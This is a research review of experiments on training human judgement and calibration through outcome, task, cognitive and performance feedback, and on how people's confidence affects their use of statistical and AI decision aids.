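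Todd and Hammond introduced cognitive feedback the same year. After each of eight blocks of 25 trials, participants saw their achievement, how strongly their answers depended on each cue, and how strongly the correct answers did. They reached significantly higher achievement than participants who received outcome feedback. Several later experiments, including one by Hammond, Summers and Deane in 1973, also found that people learned more slowly from outcomes alone. In 1976 Holzworth and Doherty found that adding cognitive feedback to outcome feedback could make performance worse, which suggests that the correct answers were sometimes a distraction.

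### Why correct answers teach slowly

In a noisy task, even someone who follows the best possible rule will be wrong on many trials, and the correct answer does not show whether an error came from the rule or from chance. Brehmer's explanation, as Dhami and Mumpower summarise it, is that people change their rule to do better, cannot tell from the noisy answers whether the change helped, and so keep changing it. In the early 1970s, he found that people are less consistent when the task is less predictable. An unpredictable task therefore lowers the best achievement anyone can reach, and people also fall further short of it.

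A small calculation shows how large this second loss can be. Suppose a person already knows the right weight for every cue, but after each trial shifts the next prediction up or down by a fraction λ of the latest error. If the shift on one trial is *b* and the random error is ε, the shift on the next trial is (1 − λ)*b* + λε. In the long run the variance of the shift, *V*, stays the same from trial to trial, so with a noise variance of σ²

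$$V=(1-\lambda)^2V+\lambda^2\sigma^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V=\frac{\lambda\,\sigma^2}{2-\lambda}.$$

This variation is unrelated to the cues, so it lowers consistency. The table shows its effect in the lens model equation, with matching and the variance of the truth both set to 1.

| Predictability of the task | Fraction of each error corrected | Consistency | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
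| 0.8 | none | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | one tenth | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | one half | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | none | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | one tenth | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | one half | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Correcting half of each error lowers achievement by 8% in the more predictable task and by 29% in the noisier one. Correcting only a tenth lowers it much less, but a person then needs about seven trials to halve an initial mistake. Anyone who learns from single outcomes must therefore trade speed of learning against steadiness of judgement. A trainer can avoid this trade-off by telling people how the cues relate to the truth.

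Noise only partly explains why outcome feedback teaches people less than cognitive feedback. *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties* (Adelman, 1981) compared the two in three conditions, which differed in how well the task's content matched its real properties. When the content gave people no information about the task, they reached higher achievement with cognitive feedback, even when the task was perfectly predictable and random error could not have misled them. A more likely reason is that each answer reflects all the cues at once, so a person needs many answers, and some arithmetic, to separate their effects.

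Adelman's result also suggests that task information helps most when people cannot tell from the cues' names how to use them. A participant given cues called A and B starts with no idea what to do with them, whereas a doctor who reads "nucleus size" already has an expectation, which may be right or wrong. The large benefits that experimenters found with unfamiliar cues may therefore shrink in work where people can infer most of what they need from the names.

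### Which part of cognitive feedback helps

Todd and Hammond showed their participants several kinds of information together, so nobody could tell which kind had helped. In their 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor concluded that it was probably the task information.

In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) had 133 undergraduates predict how many games major league baseball teams had won. A week later, the students received one of five kinds of feedback and did the task again.

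| Feedback before the second session | Better than no feedback? |
|---|---|
| Task information | Yes |
| Cognitive information | No |
| Task and cognitive information | Yes, but no better than task information alone |
| Task, cognitive and functional validity information | Yes, but no better than task information alone |
| None | (comparison group) |

The benefit appeared in both achievement and the accuracy of the predictions, but the students did not notice it. The groups did not differ in how understandable or helpful they found their feedback, so asking users which kind they liked would not have helped a designer choose among them.

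Castellan had already explained why cognitive information might do so little by itself. A person who learns only how strongly their answers depend on each cue cannot tell whether those weights are appropriate. Seeing the true weights as well lets them compare the two.

The evidence that extra components added nothing is weaker than the evidence that task information helped. With about 27 students in each group, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is a large effect, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Using the first session's scores as a baseline would make the comparison more sensitive, but it could still have missed a modest gain from adding cognitive information.

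Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, repeated the experiment with 323 students. They kept the four kinds of feedback and dropped the group without any. They also varied whether the feedback came as text and numbers or as graphs, and whether it included further elaboration. Task information was again necessary for improvement. Format and elaboration made little difference to performance or to the students' reactions. With about 80 students for each kind of feedback, the same simple comparison could detect a difference of a little under half a standard deviation.

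In both experiments, students who received functional validity information, which shows how well their judgements matched the outcomes, also received task and cognitive information. The 1994 paper describes the earlier result as showing that task information, not cognitive or functional validity information, is the necessary component. This conclusion is fair for cognitive information, which one group received alone. For functional validity information, the experiments show only that it added nothing detectable when people had the other two. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to the value of information about a predictor's errors, which is also functional validity information.

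The 1994 finding about format probably does not extend to tasks with curved relations, where graphs may matter more. Castellan describes a 1971 experiment by Hammond in which the relation between cues and truth was essentially curved. Participants did no better when they received the relation as a correlation coefficient, but they improved when they saw a graph or read a description of it. A correlation summarises only straight-line relations well. If the truth is highest for middling values of a cue and falls off evenly on both sides, the correlation is zero even though the cue is very informative.

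### Cases that do not fit

Castellan's own experiment is the largest of these studies, and it found no benefit from task information at all. All his students saw the correct arrow after every trial. Every 10 or 20 trials they also saw a message for five seconds, and its content depended on their group:

- how strongly each cue was related to the correct arrow, which is task information;
- how strongly each cue was related to their own answers, which is cognitive information;
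- both of these;
- the percentage of their answers that were correct.

Groups received messages about the last 20 trials, all trials so far, both, or neither. The kind of message made no systematic difference to the proportion of correct answers. In a more negative summary, Castellan reports that no kind of feedback improved performance and that every kind except the percentage correct made it worse.

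This is partly because the best rule in his second task was to follow the stronger cue every time, even though the two cues had correlations of about 0.4 and 0.6 with the arrow. A student who learns that the weaker cue has a weight of 0.4 may reasonably feel that it should have some influence, but following it on some of the trials where the cues conflict reduces the number of correct answers. If the task had asked for a numerical prediction, the student could have used the same weights directly to decide how much each cue should move the answer.

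*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (Weston, Newell and colleagues, 2009) offers another explanation. Extra feedback usually helps in tasks with numerical cues and often fails, or does harm, in tasks with categories. Three experiments showed that it can help in tasks with categories too, if people can infer from it which value of each cue goes with which outcome (the cue's polarity). Castellan had told his students that a weight of 0 meant a useless cue and a weight of 1 a perfect one. A student who reads "0.6" for shape knows that shape matters, but still has to find out whether squares go with left arrows or right ones. Weston and colleagues' participants seem to have used polarity to form a simple linear rule, even though the task was not linear.

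Other evidence suggests that cognitive information can be useful. Youmans and Stone (2005), in *To thy own self be true*, had participants judge the incomes of people who had answered the General Social Survey, a large American survey, then gave them feedback and had them judge the same people again. Cognitive information alone had little effect, as in the baseball experiments, but combining it with task information improved accuracy more than any other condition did.

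Youmans and Stone measured accuracy by the average squared error, which they split into parts. In its basic form the split is

$$\text{MSE}=(\bar J-\bar Y)^2+s_J^2+s_Y^2-2\,r_a\,s_J\,s_Y,$$

where $\bar J$ and $\bar Y$ are the means of the judgements and the true values, $s_J$ and $s_Y$ are their standard deviations, and $r_a$ is achievement. Suppose incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, and someone's guesses are right on average and have a correlation of 0.5 with the true incomes. If the guesses are as spread out as the incomes, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is $20,000, no better than guessing the average income for everyone. If the person halves the spread of the guesses around their average, the typical error falls to about $17,300, although achievement is exactly the same.

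Task information worked partly by reducing the spread of the judgements and making people apply their rules more consistently. People who state over-extreme probabilities need a similar reduction in spread, so this is some of the best evidence from the older research that task information could help calibration. The evidence is indirect, because the participants judged incomes rather than how likely they were to be right.

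The baseball and income experiments gave different results for cognitive information, possibly because their tasks, measures or sample sizes differed. In both, information about people's own weights was of little use without information about the right ones. A trainer who has task information should give it first and can then add cognitive information at little risk, but Castellan's results are a reason to test the combination before relying on it.

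#### When some of the information is irrelevant

Real records contain much information that is irrelevant to the decision. In *Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Durbin (1991) added irrelevant cues to tasks of high and low predictability. Students who could call up cognitive feedback had higher achievement, consistency and matching than those who could not. But the feedback included the students' own weights, their consistency, the weights behind the correct decisions and the outcomes, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the difference.

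Durbin also describes a 1984 study by Gaeth and Shanteau, who tested people trained to judge soil. Moisture influenced their judgements of a soil's texture, although it is irrelevant to texture. Training by lecture or interactive practice made them more accurate and reduced the influence of moisture, and a follow-up found that the benefit lasted for a year. Few studies test people with relevant training, and even fewer show that the effect of a short course lasts.

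### Scores that make people worse

The feedback so far has told people about the task or their own rule, but trainers also give scores. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) point out in *Learning From Feedback* that a score both gives information about how the task works and evaluates the person, who can't easily separate the two. A student who gets a low mark for an essay may have written badly or may have a strict teacher.

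In their first experiment, 121 people around the University of Chicago saw the value of one cue and chose a number between 1 and 1,000. The computer gave them points according to

$$\text{points}=500-\alpha\,(\text{answer}-\text{correct value})^2.$$

The participants did not know the formula. The constant α set how much an error reduced the score, and it was 0.01 for a lenient group, 0.05 for an intermediate group and 0.50 for an exacting group. For an error of 50, the lenient group got 475 points, the intermediate group got 375 and the exacting group lost 750. The cue had a correlation of 0.99 with the correct value, so there was very little noise. Half of each group could earn up to $5 based on their average score, and the other half were not paid for points.

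| Second round of 30 trials | Lenient | Intermediate | Exacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 150 | 106 | 161 |
| Random variation in answers (standard deviation) | 107 | 96 | 144 |
| People whose average score was above zero | 68% | 46% | 5% |

The intermediate group did best at the task and at explaining in writing how it worked. Hogarth and colleagues think this is because lenient scores barely distinguish a good answer from a fair one, while exacting scores are so often negative that people abandon rules they should be refining. The exacting group's answers varied more, which supports the second part of this explanation. Brehmer also described people abandoning rules in this way, but here severe scoring produced the behaviour in a task with almost no noise.

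Payment helped only in the leniently scored group, where it reduced the average error over both rounds from 211 to 141. In the exacting group, people with a payment at stake had an average error of 199, against 181 for those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hogarth and colleagues also describe a 1986 experiment in which Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave people a rule that would have let them choose correctly 70% of the time. People with incentives were more willing to abandon the rule, and did worse than people without. Someone supervising a good but imperfect predictor is in a very similar position, and may be tempted to overrule it more often when more depends on the result.

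*The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis of the wider literature on feedback by Kluger and DeNisi, combined 607 effects from experiments in which people received information about their performance on a task. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of cases.

Sampling error alone would not produce so many negative effects. The 607 effects are based on 23,663 observations, or about 39 each. If every intervention had the same true benefit of 0.41, roughly one in ten experiments of that size would show a negative effect. The actual share was more than three times as high, so some interventions made people perform worse.

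Kluger and DeNisi also found that whether the feedback was positive or negative did not explain the harm. This seems to conflict with Hogarth and colleagues' account, in which negative scores drive people to change their rules. Both could be right, because the meta-analysis covers many kinds of work, and in some of them a person told of a failure can simply try harder. In a judgement task, trying harder can mean changing the rule again. The meta-analysis concerns information about performance, so it provides little evidence about the risks of task information.

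### Students, short sessions and straight lines

Most of these participants were students who worked for less than an hour. Castellan's 300 trials took roughly half an hour, and the baseball students received feedback once. People who use a predictor every day might learn from outcomes even if a student would learn nothing from them in one session. They might also forget weights they had seen on a single screen. Of these participants, only the soil judges were tested after a year.

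The tasks in these experiments were mostly linear and did not change, which favours feedback in the form of cue weights. Deane, Hammond and Summers found in 1972 that people have trouble learning curved relations and applying them consistently once they know them. According to Dhami and Mumpower, people adapt slowly to changes in the weights and usually handle overlapping cues badly. Doctors and loan officers face all of these difficulties, and they often don't find out the true outcome.

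Achievement, the usual measure, also does not detect some calibration errors. If a doctor adds 20 percentage points to every probability she states, her achievement stays the same but her calibration gets much worse. Castellan's students never stated a probability, so their results cannot show whether they knew how often they were right.

Hogarth and colleagues asked people to rank their own performance against that of other students at the university. Although the screen showed a running average of their points from the start, people's rankings after 30 trials were almost unrelated to their scores, with a correlation of 0.10. After 60 trials the correlation was 0.42.

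## Experiments on training people's confidence in their own judgement

Hogarth and colleagues' participants could hardly judge how well they were doing, even with a running score on the screen. Not knowing this does more harm when a person has a predictor to consult. Suppose a doctor is right on 70% of cells but believes she is right on 90%, and she consults a model that is right on 80%. Even if she knows the model's accuracy exactly, she may keep her own answer every time they disagree, and so stay at 70%. Learning about the model's average accuracy won't help her unless she also learns about her own.

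*The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes another 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, who asked people which of three baseball players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. Everyone was given the rule of always picking the player whose team finished highest, and was told that it would be right about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball were more confident, followed the rule less and got fewer answers right.

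Doctors have neglected useful decision aids. Corey and Merenstein developed a formula in 1987 for detecting acute heart disease. When they made it optional, physicians in the same emergency room used it on only 2.8% of patients. Low use does not prove overconfidence, because using a formula takes effort and some professionals may feel that relying on one is a dereliction of duty.

### Who gains from an AI's advice

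In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who know their own accuracy benefit more from an AI's predictions. They recruited 732 people online, showed them 160 photographs of faces, half of them of people over 21, and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. They showed 493 participants a model's probability on half of the photographs, while the other 239 always worked alone. The model was well calibrated, and its accuracy would have put it in the top 6% of people working alone. Participants who saw its predictions knew that it was better than the average person but not as good as the best.

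Four in five people were overconfident when they worked alone, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from 65.5%. Even so, 68% of the people who had the AI would have done better by following it every time.

Caplin and colleagues measured each person's calibration as the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy, then estimated how the benefit of the AI depended on this gap and on the person's accuracy without the AI. The table applies their estimates to people one standard deviation above or below the average on each measure.

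| Gain in accuracy from the AI | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate alone | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| More accurate alone | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

People who were not very good at the task and knew it gained the most. More confident people lost relatively more on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people lost relatively more where it was wrong. We would expect this if people decide whether to switch by comparing the AI with themselves.

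Nobody in this experiment received calibration training, so something else about the well-calibrated people may have helped them. General intelligence is an obvious candidate, but the estimate hardly changed when Caplin and colleagues controlled for scores on a short reasoning test. The AI reduced the accuracy gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles from 5.8 points to 3.9, and they calculated that the gap would fall to 2.3 if everyone were perfectly calibrated. That calculation assumes that people trained to be well calibrated would benefit as much as people who already are. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites similar evidence from Ma and colleagues (2024), who found that better-calibrated people relied on an AI more selectively and performed better with it.

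### Performance feedback and task information

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) made the best-known attempt to train calibration. According to Stone and Opel's *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (2000), participants completed 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. After every session they saw a graph of their calibration and several scores, including one for overconfidence, and an experimenter discussed the results with them for 5 to 10 minutes. Their calibration clearly improved, with most of the improvement coming from the first session, but their discrimination did not change.

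This is to be expected, because calibration feedback contains no information that separates right answers from wrong ones. Benson and Önkal (1992) tested the point more directly by having people forecast American football games. Calibration feedback improved the forecasters' calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence. Discrimination feedback improved nothing, because people can't learn how to distinguish a winning team from a losing one from a low discrimination score.

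Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) found the opposite effect. Personal performance feedback improved discrimination but did not change calibration. Stone and Opel suspect that this result was an artefact. Participants had to produce their own answers, and the experimenters dropped every question that a participant left blank, more than a third of the total, which left few judgements per person. If the feedback made people nervous about evaluation and led them to use a wider variety of probabilities, their measured discrimination would have risen without any gain in skill.

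The size of this artefact is easy to work out. Suppose someone distributes *N* answers at random over *K* different probabilities, so that the probabilities carry no information. Chance alone will make the success rate differ between the *K* groups, and the expected resolution is

$$\frac{(K-1)\,U}{N},$$

where *U* is the uncertainty from the Brier decomposition. With 50 answers of which half are right, this comes to 0.010 for someone who uses three different probabilities and 0.050 for someone who uses eleven. A trainer who compares discrimination before and after a course should therefore have many judgements from each person, or sort them into the same few groups both times.

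Task information, by contrast, does more for discrimination than for calibration. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed people samples of European and American handwriting before asking them to tell the two apart. People who had studied the samples discriminated better and got 71% right, against 51% for people who had not. Their calibration was also better, but probably because the task had become easier, rather than because they had learned anything about their own confidence. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones (the hard–easy effect), and best calibrated when they get between 70% and 80% right. Studying the samples brought accuracy into that range, which would have improved calibration by itself.

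These experiments used different tasks, which might explain their different results. Stone and Opel therefore gave both kinds of feedback in one subject, art history. By "environmental feedback" they meant any information about the subject matter, such as a doctor learning that high fever is associated with pneumonia. This is broader than the cue correlations used in the lens-model experiments, but both are task information.

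| Experiment | Feedback | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) | Performance | Better | No change |
| Benson and Önkal (1992) | Performance (calibration) | Better | No change |
| Benson and Önkal (1992) | Performance (discrimination) | No change | No change |
| Sharp and colleagues (1988) | Performance | No change | Better, perhaps an artefact |
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) | Task information | Better, probably because the task became easier | Better |
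| Stone and Opel | Performance | Less overconfidence | No change |
| Stone and Opel | Task information | More overconfidence | Better |

Teaching people about a task can make them more overconfident, as the last row shows. If a short art-history lesson raises someone's accuracy from 60% to 65% but their confidence from 70% to 80%, they know more but are worse at judging when to accept help.

The contrast partly applies to a predictor's errors and weights. An overall error rate is performance feedback about the model, so it can correct how much users trust the model overall but can't help them tell which predictions to doubt. If users learn something about the task from a model's weights, they could become overconfident in their own corrections, as the art-history participants did in their answers. A table of errors by type of case combines both kinds of feedback, since it gives success rates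 and also separates the cases.

Many later training programmes, including the one that Kelly and Mandel (2024) studied with intelligence analysts, combine expert instruction with personal feedback, which makes it harder to tell which component works. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* points out that such courses are also difficult to offer widely, because they need a skilled teacher and often take several sessions.

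### The dispute over outcome feedback

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites Baranski and Petrusic (1994) and Martin and Mandel (2025) as evidence that neither outcome feedback nor payment by a proper scoring rule improves calibration. Outcome feedback means showing people the correct answer after every case. It would be an easier way to train calibration if it worked, and in principle people could use it to count how often they were right when they said 90%.

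Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, reached a more favourable conclusion. For each of 20 unnamed countries, participants saw ten years of inflation figures, forecast the next year's figure, and gave the probability that their forecast was within 20% of the true figure. One group saw the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts but not after the last ten, and the other group never saw it. This design separates learning from motivation. If feedback helps only because people try harder when they expect to see the answer, the benefit should disappear when the answers stop.

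| Confidence minus success rate | First ten countries | Last ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| True figure shown for the first ten | 24 points | 24 points |
| True figure never shown | 29 points | 38 points |

The benefit remained after the answers stopped, so Niu and Harvey attribute it to learning. The feedback prevented the rise in overconfidence that occurred in the other group, whose members apparently mistook practice for improvement, but it did not lower overconfidence over the course of the experiment. The groups did not differ significantly on the first ten countries. Niu and Harvey tested whether the benefit lasted only on the last ten countries in the same study, and they leave open whether it would survive for hours or days.

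A larger experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, compared giving people the answers after every forecast, every second forecast and every fifth. Feedback reduced overconfidence by 4 or 5 points on average, and more frequent feedback did not reduce it further. One or two reminders of how hard the task was seem to have been enough to produce the reduction.

People learned only that average difficulty. In both experiments, they were much more overconfident about countries whose inflation was hard to forecast, and feedback lowered overconfidence by about the same amount for hard and easy countries. Even with feedback, participants in the first experiment had an average Brier score of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Feedback did not make the forecasts themselves more accurate, because it reduced people's tendency to forecast too high but also made their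 forecasts more erratic, and the two effects cancelled out.

#### Which differences between the tasks matter

Niu and Harvey reviewed earlier work and concluded that outcome feedback helps when the questions are related but not when they are unrelated. This is plausible, because knowing how often your past inflation forecasts were right is relevant to your next forecast, whereas your score on miscellaneous trivia may tell you little about the next question. In a 1993 experiment by Winman and Juslin, people repeatedly judged which of two causes of death was more common, and feedback eliminated their overconfidence. In a 1988 study, Keren used unrelated general-knowledge questions and found that feedback had no effect.

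The evidence for the rule is weaker than this suggests. Subbotin (1996) asked people a set of closely related questions about which of two European capitals or countries was larger. Feedback reduced underconfidence on the easy questions but had no effect on overconfidence on the hard ones. In Benson and Önkal's experiment, people who received only the football results became less overconfident over four weeks, but their calibration across the whole scale got worse. The experiment also had no comparison group that received no results.

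Sieck and Arkes provide a clearer exception. Their participants predicted how 120 people had answered the same survey question, with or without seeing each correct answer, and then predicted the answers of 60 more people without feedback. Although the two sets of predictions were very closely related, participants who had seen the answers were only 1 or 2 points less overconfident than those who had not, a difference easily explained by chance. With 52 people who saw the answers and 58 who did not, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. It would very probably have detected the 14-point gap at the end of Niu and Harvey's first experiment, but it could have missed the smaller effect in their second.

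The size of the initial error may also matter. Niu and Harvey's forecasters came within 20% of the truth about a quarter of the time but thought they did so about half the time. By a rough calculation, someone who kept an exact tally would need about ten cases to distinguish a gap that large from chance. Sieck and Arkes's participants were right on about 61% of cases, but their average confidence was 76%. Distinguishing that smaller gap from chance takes about forty cases, and the participants had to keep the tally in their heads.

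Sieck had already proposed a different reason why experience might fail. If people judge a case by the first few similar ones they recall, their confidence depends on a tiny sample, however many cases they have seen. Suppose 70% of similar cases turn out the same way and a person recalls three. All three will agree 37% of the time. When they do, the person may feel certain but will be right only 67% of the time.

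Perceptual judgements differ because people often start out underconfident. Keren found that feedback did not correct underconfidence in such tasks, as did Winman and Juslin. Olsson and Juslin found that training with feedback increased underconfidence when people judged one stimulus at a time, but had little or no effect when they compared two. Baranski and Petrusic's experiments also concerned perceptual judgements, so their negative result need not apply to forecasts. However, Caplin and colleagues cite a 2022 study of feedback on perceptual decisions, by Haddara and Rahnev, among those in which training improved calibration, so whether a task is perceptual does not reliably predict whether training will work.

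Outcome feedback can reduce large, general overconfidence when past cases resemble future ones, but it does not do so reliably. Performance feedback has worked better, probably because the trainer tallies people's results for them.

### Feedback on a person's own pattern of errors

In *Debiasing judgmental decisions by providing individual error pattern feedback*, Balla and Setzer built software that automatically looks for a systematic bias in a person's past estimates and reports it to them. They tested it on 97 students, who estimated the populations of countries, the lengths of rivers and the heights of mountains. After 15 questions, 51 of the students saw their average percentage error and the correct answer to each question. The other 46 saw an otherwise blank page inviting them to take a break. Everyone then answered 15 new questions.

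For each answer, the students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the truth. For 76 of the 97 students, fewer than half of the ranges in the first set contained it.

Students used the feedback on their estimates. The average error moved in the right direction for 82% of those who received feedback and 54% of those who did not. Students with feedback were also more likely to make their biggest correction on the type of question where they had been least accurate. It is less clear whether feedback made their estimates more accurate. The typical size of the error fell for 65% of students with feedback and 52% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). The paper's summary nevertheless presents the reduction in error as a result.

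Balla and Setzer also calculated what would have happened if a machine had applied each person's average correction to every later answer. In the group without feedback, this would have reduced the typical error for only 26% of people. Correcting every answer by an average percentage error can make good estimates worse, because an estimate can be hundreds of per cent too high but never more than 100% too low. A student who gets 14 answers exactly right and one four times too large has an average error of +20%. Dividing every later estimate by 1.2 would then make the good ones about 17% too low. The students could avoid this because they also saw which answers had caused the average. If the machine had corrected each type of question separately, 50% of people would have improved.

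### From better calibration to better use of an aid

Unlike the training experiments described so far, Sieck and Arkes's gave people an aid to use afterwards, to test whether reducing overconfidence would make them consult it. Participants played newly hired attorneys who had to predict whether potential jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end his or her own life. The "jurors" were real respondents to the General Social Survey. Participants saw five cues about each juror, such as age and attendance at religious services, and could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction. They read that the equation had been right on 77% of the cases used to build it. It was right on 74% of new cases.

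In the first experiment, participants clicked the button on only 30% to 43% of the test cases. Those with access to the equation got 65% right, compared with about 61% for those without it. Both groups would have done better by relying on the best single cue, which was right 70% of the time.

Afterwards, participants estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. The instructions reminded them that exactly one of the two must be right each time. People who had seen the correct answers in training estimated 49%, while those who hadn't seen them estimated 61%. Both groups had actually been right about 25% of the time. Outcome feedback made people more modest in retrospect, but it did not significantly reduce their overconfidence on individual cases or make them consult the equation more.

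The second experiment added simple performance feedback. After 120 cases, some participants saw a bar chart of their average confidence beside their percentage correct, with separate charts for the cases where they had agreed and disagreed with the equation. This feedback had no detectable effect. In a different exercise, participants were asked after every 40 cases whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. They later consulted the equation more, perhaps because the question had made them look at it often enough to get used to it, but they were no less overconfident.

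In the third experiment, Sieck and Arkes made the performance feedback harder to ignore. After seeing the chart, participants had to correctly enter from memory their average confidence, their percentage correct, and the direction and size of the adjustment they needed before the program would continue. In a separate check without the equation, this exercise lowered average confidence from 75% to 71%, while accuracy stayed about the same. The main experiment, with 75 students, introduced the equation only after the exercise.

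| Test cases in the third experiment | No feedback | Demanding feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Correct | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |

This is the best evidence in these studies that training people about their own judgement can improve how they use a predictor. The feedback contained no information about the equation's weights or errors, yet people used the equation more and got more answers right. Overconfidence fell because accuracy rose to match confidence. Sieck and Arkes suggest that average confidence stayed the same because people who consulted the equation also adopted its stated probabilities, which averaged about 75%.

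The training did not teach people when to disagree with the equation. When trained participants overruled it, they still thought they were right 54% of the time, which was 34 points too high. The training also did not improve their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In both groups, average confidence was only 5 points higher on correct answers than on incorrect ones. Trained participants were still less accurate than someone could expect to be by simply copying the equation.

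### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

Li and colleagues (2025) found that when people worked with an AI and saw how confident it was, their confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's average confidence and stayed there, an effect known as confidence alignment. This worsened calibration for most of their participants, who were overconfident to begin with. The danger is greatest with a very accurate model. A calibrated model that is right 94% of the time has an average confidence of 94%, so a novice who is right 70% of the time and adopts that average will be overconfident by 24 percentage points.

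*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports an experiment on whether the same drift could be useful. The experimenters recruited 300 novices online to judge the probability that a white blood cell was a blast. Participants studied 40 labelled examples, then went through three phases:

- 100 cells, with the true cell type shown after each judgement;
- 100 cells, with the model's output shown after each judgement in place of the truth;
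- a test without the model or any feedback, from which the analysis used 120 cells.

All participants saw predictions from the same model, which was right on about 94% of cells, but each group of 100 saw a different display. The original display gave the model's probabilities. These were too cautious because the developers had trained the model to predict the average probability given by skilled human annotators, so it had learned a human level of uncertainty. For the recalibrated display, the experimenters made the probabilities more extreme to match the model's accuracy, so that more than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%. This reduced the model's reliability error from 0.036 to 0.005 without changing which cells it classified as blasts. The third display gave only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

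| Display | Reliability error, first phase | Change by the test | Slope, first phase | Change by the test | Accuracy, first phase | Change by the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 0.063 | −0.020 | 0.29 | +0.26 | 70% | +4 points |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | almost none | 0.28 | almost none | 69% | +3 points |
| Category only | 0.067 | almost none | 0.29 | +0.05 | 67% | +3 points |

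Only the cautious display substantially improved calibration. In that group, the reliability error fell to 0.041 and the slope of the linear-in-log-odds curve rose to 0.55. If we ignore the curve's small intercept, when these participants said 90%, the chance of a blast was about 65% in the first phase and about 77% in the test. Their judgements were still too extreme, but much less so. Their Brier score improved from about 0.255, slightly worse than answering 50% for every cell, to about 0.22.

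The comparison with the other displays rules out some simpler explanations. All three groups had the same amount of practice and could see from the model's classifications which of their answers were probably wrong. The category-only display was correct on 94% of cells, which made it almost a form of outcome feedback, but it produced little improvement in calibration. Participants who saw the recalibrated probabilities did not become more extreme, perhaps because almost half of all judgements in the first phase were already at or below 10% or at or above 90%.

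Participants adopted the cautious display's general level of caution but did not learn from it which cells were difficult. Resolution rose by 0.010 in the group that saw this display, but this was statistically indistinguishable from the changes in the other two groups, and accuracy improved similarly in all three. The experimenters also used each group's calibration curves to undo any uniform shift in certainty, then checked whether the corrected probabilities had spread further apart, which would mean that participants had learned to tell more cells apart. The spread widened very slightly, and no more for people who had seen probabilities than for people who had seen only categories. The experimenters had not planned this analysis and judged the result from a graph, but it agrees with the other measures.

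The result therefore resembles that of performance feedback, except that nobody had to measure each learner's errors first. It also depends on the novices having been overconfident, which the cautious display happened to counteract. A skilled haematologist whose confidence already matched her accuracy might become underconfident after practising with the same display, although the experiment did not test experts.

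Hegeman and colleagues studied one visual task with one model at one level of accuracy, and they trained and tested participants in a single session of about an hour. They do not know whether the improvement lasts or transfers to other tasks. They also did not let participants use the model again after the test, so the experiment does not show whether better calibration would have helped participants decide when to follow the model.

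A display that helps train people may worsen the decisions they make while using it. A user who sees 70% on cells where the model is right 90% of the time is misinformed about the model, and Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that exaggerating an AI's confidence can improve people's immediate decisions. Hegeman and colleagues warn that their result does not justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. They want the calibrated probability to remain available and accurately disclosed, and any altered version to be openly labelled and limited to a stated purpose such as training. No group in their experiment saw an openly labelled version, so it is unknown whether learners would still become more cautious if they knew the display understated the model's confidence.

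## Experiments that gave lens-model feedback about an automated aid

Sieck and Arkes taught participants how accurate they were, but not how the equation they could consult weighted its cues. Since the early 2000s, a few human-factors researchers have given people lens-model information about the aid itself, mostly in tasks involving aircraft. These experiments come closest to testing whether users should see an aid's weights, its errors or both.

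### Compensating for a poor aid

In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*, Seong and Bisantz (2008) were concerned about what people do when an aid malfunctions. An aid typically combines many measurements into one simple estimate. People who stop trusting that estimate may ignore it, even if it still contains useful information.

A user who ignores an aid because it is less accurate than she is can miss a chance to improve. Suppose a task has a predictability of 0.85. The user knows the right cue weights but applies them with a consistency of 0.8, so her achievement is 0.68. A faulty aid also has the right cue weights, but random errors reduce its achievement to 0.60. If her random errors are unrelated to the aid's, she can raise her achievement to 0.73 by combining its predictions with her own judgements and giving the aid about 39% of the weight.

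Participants in Seong and Bisantz's experiment identified aircraft with the help of aids of varying quality. Some also received meta-information, the researchers' term for lens-model feedback about the aid. The aid's quality affected both performance and trust. Participants who received the feedback performed significantly better than those who didn't, and their trust matched the aid's quality more closely. Seong and Bisantz conclude that people can compensate for a poor aid when they have this feedback.

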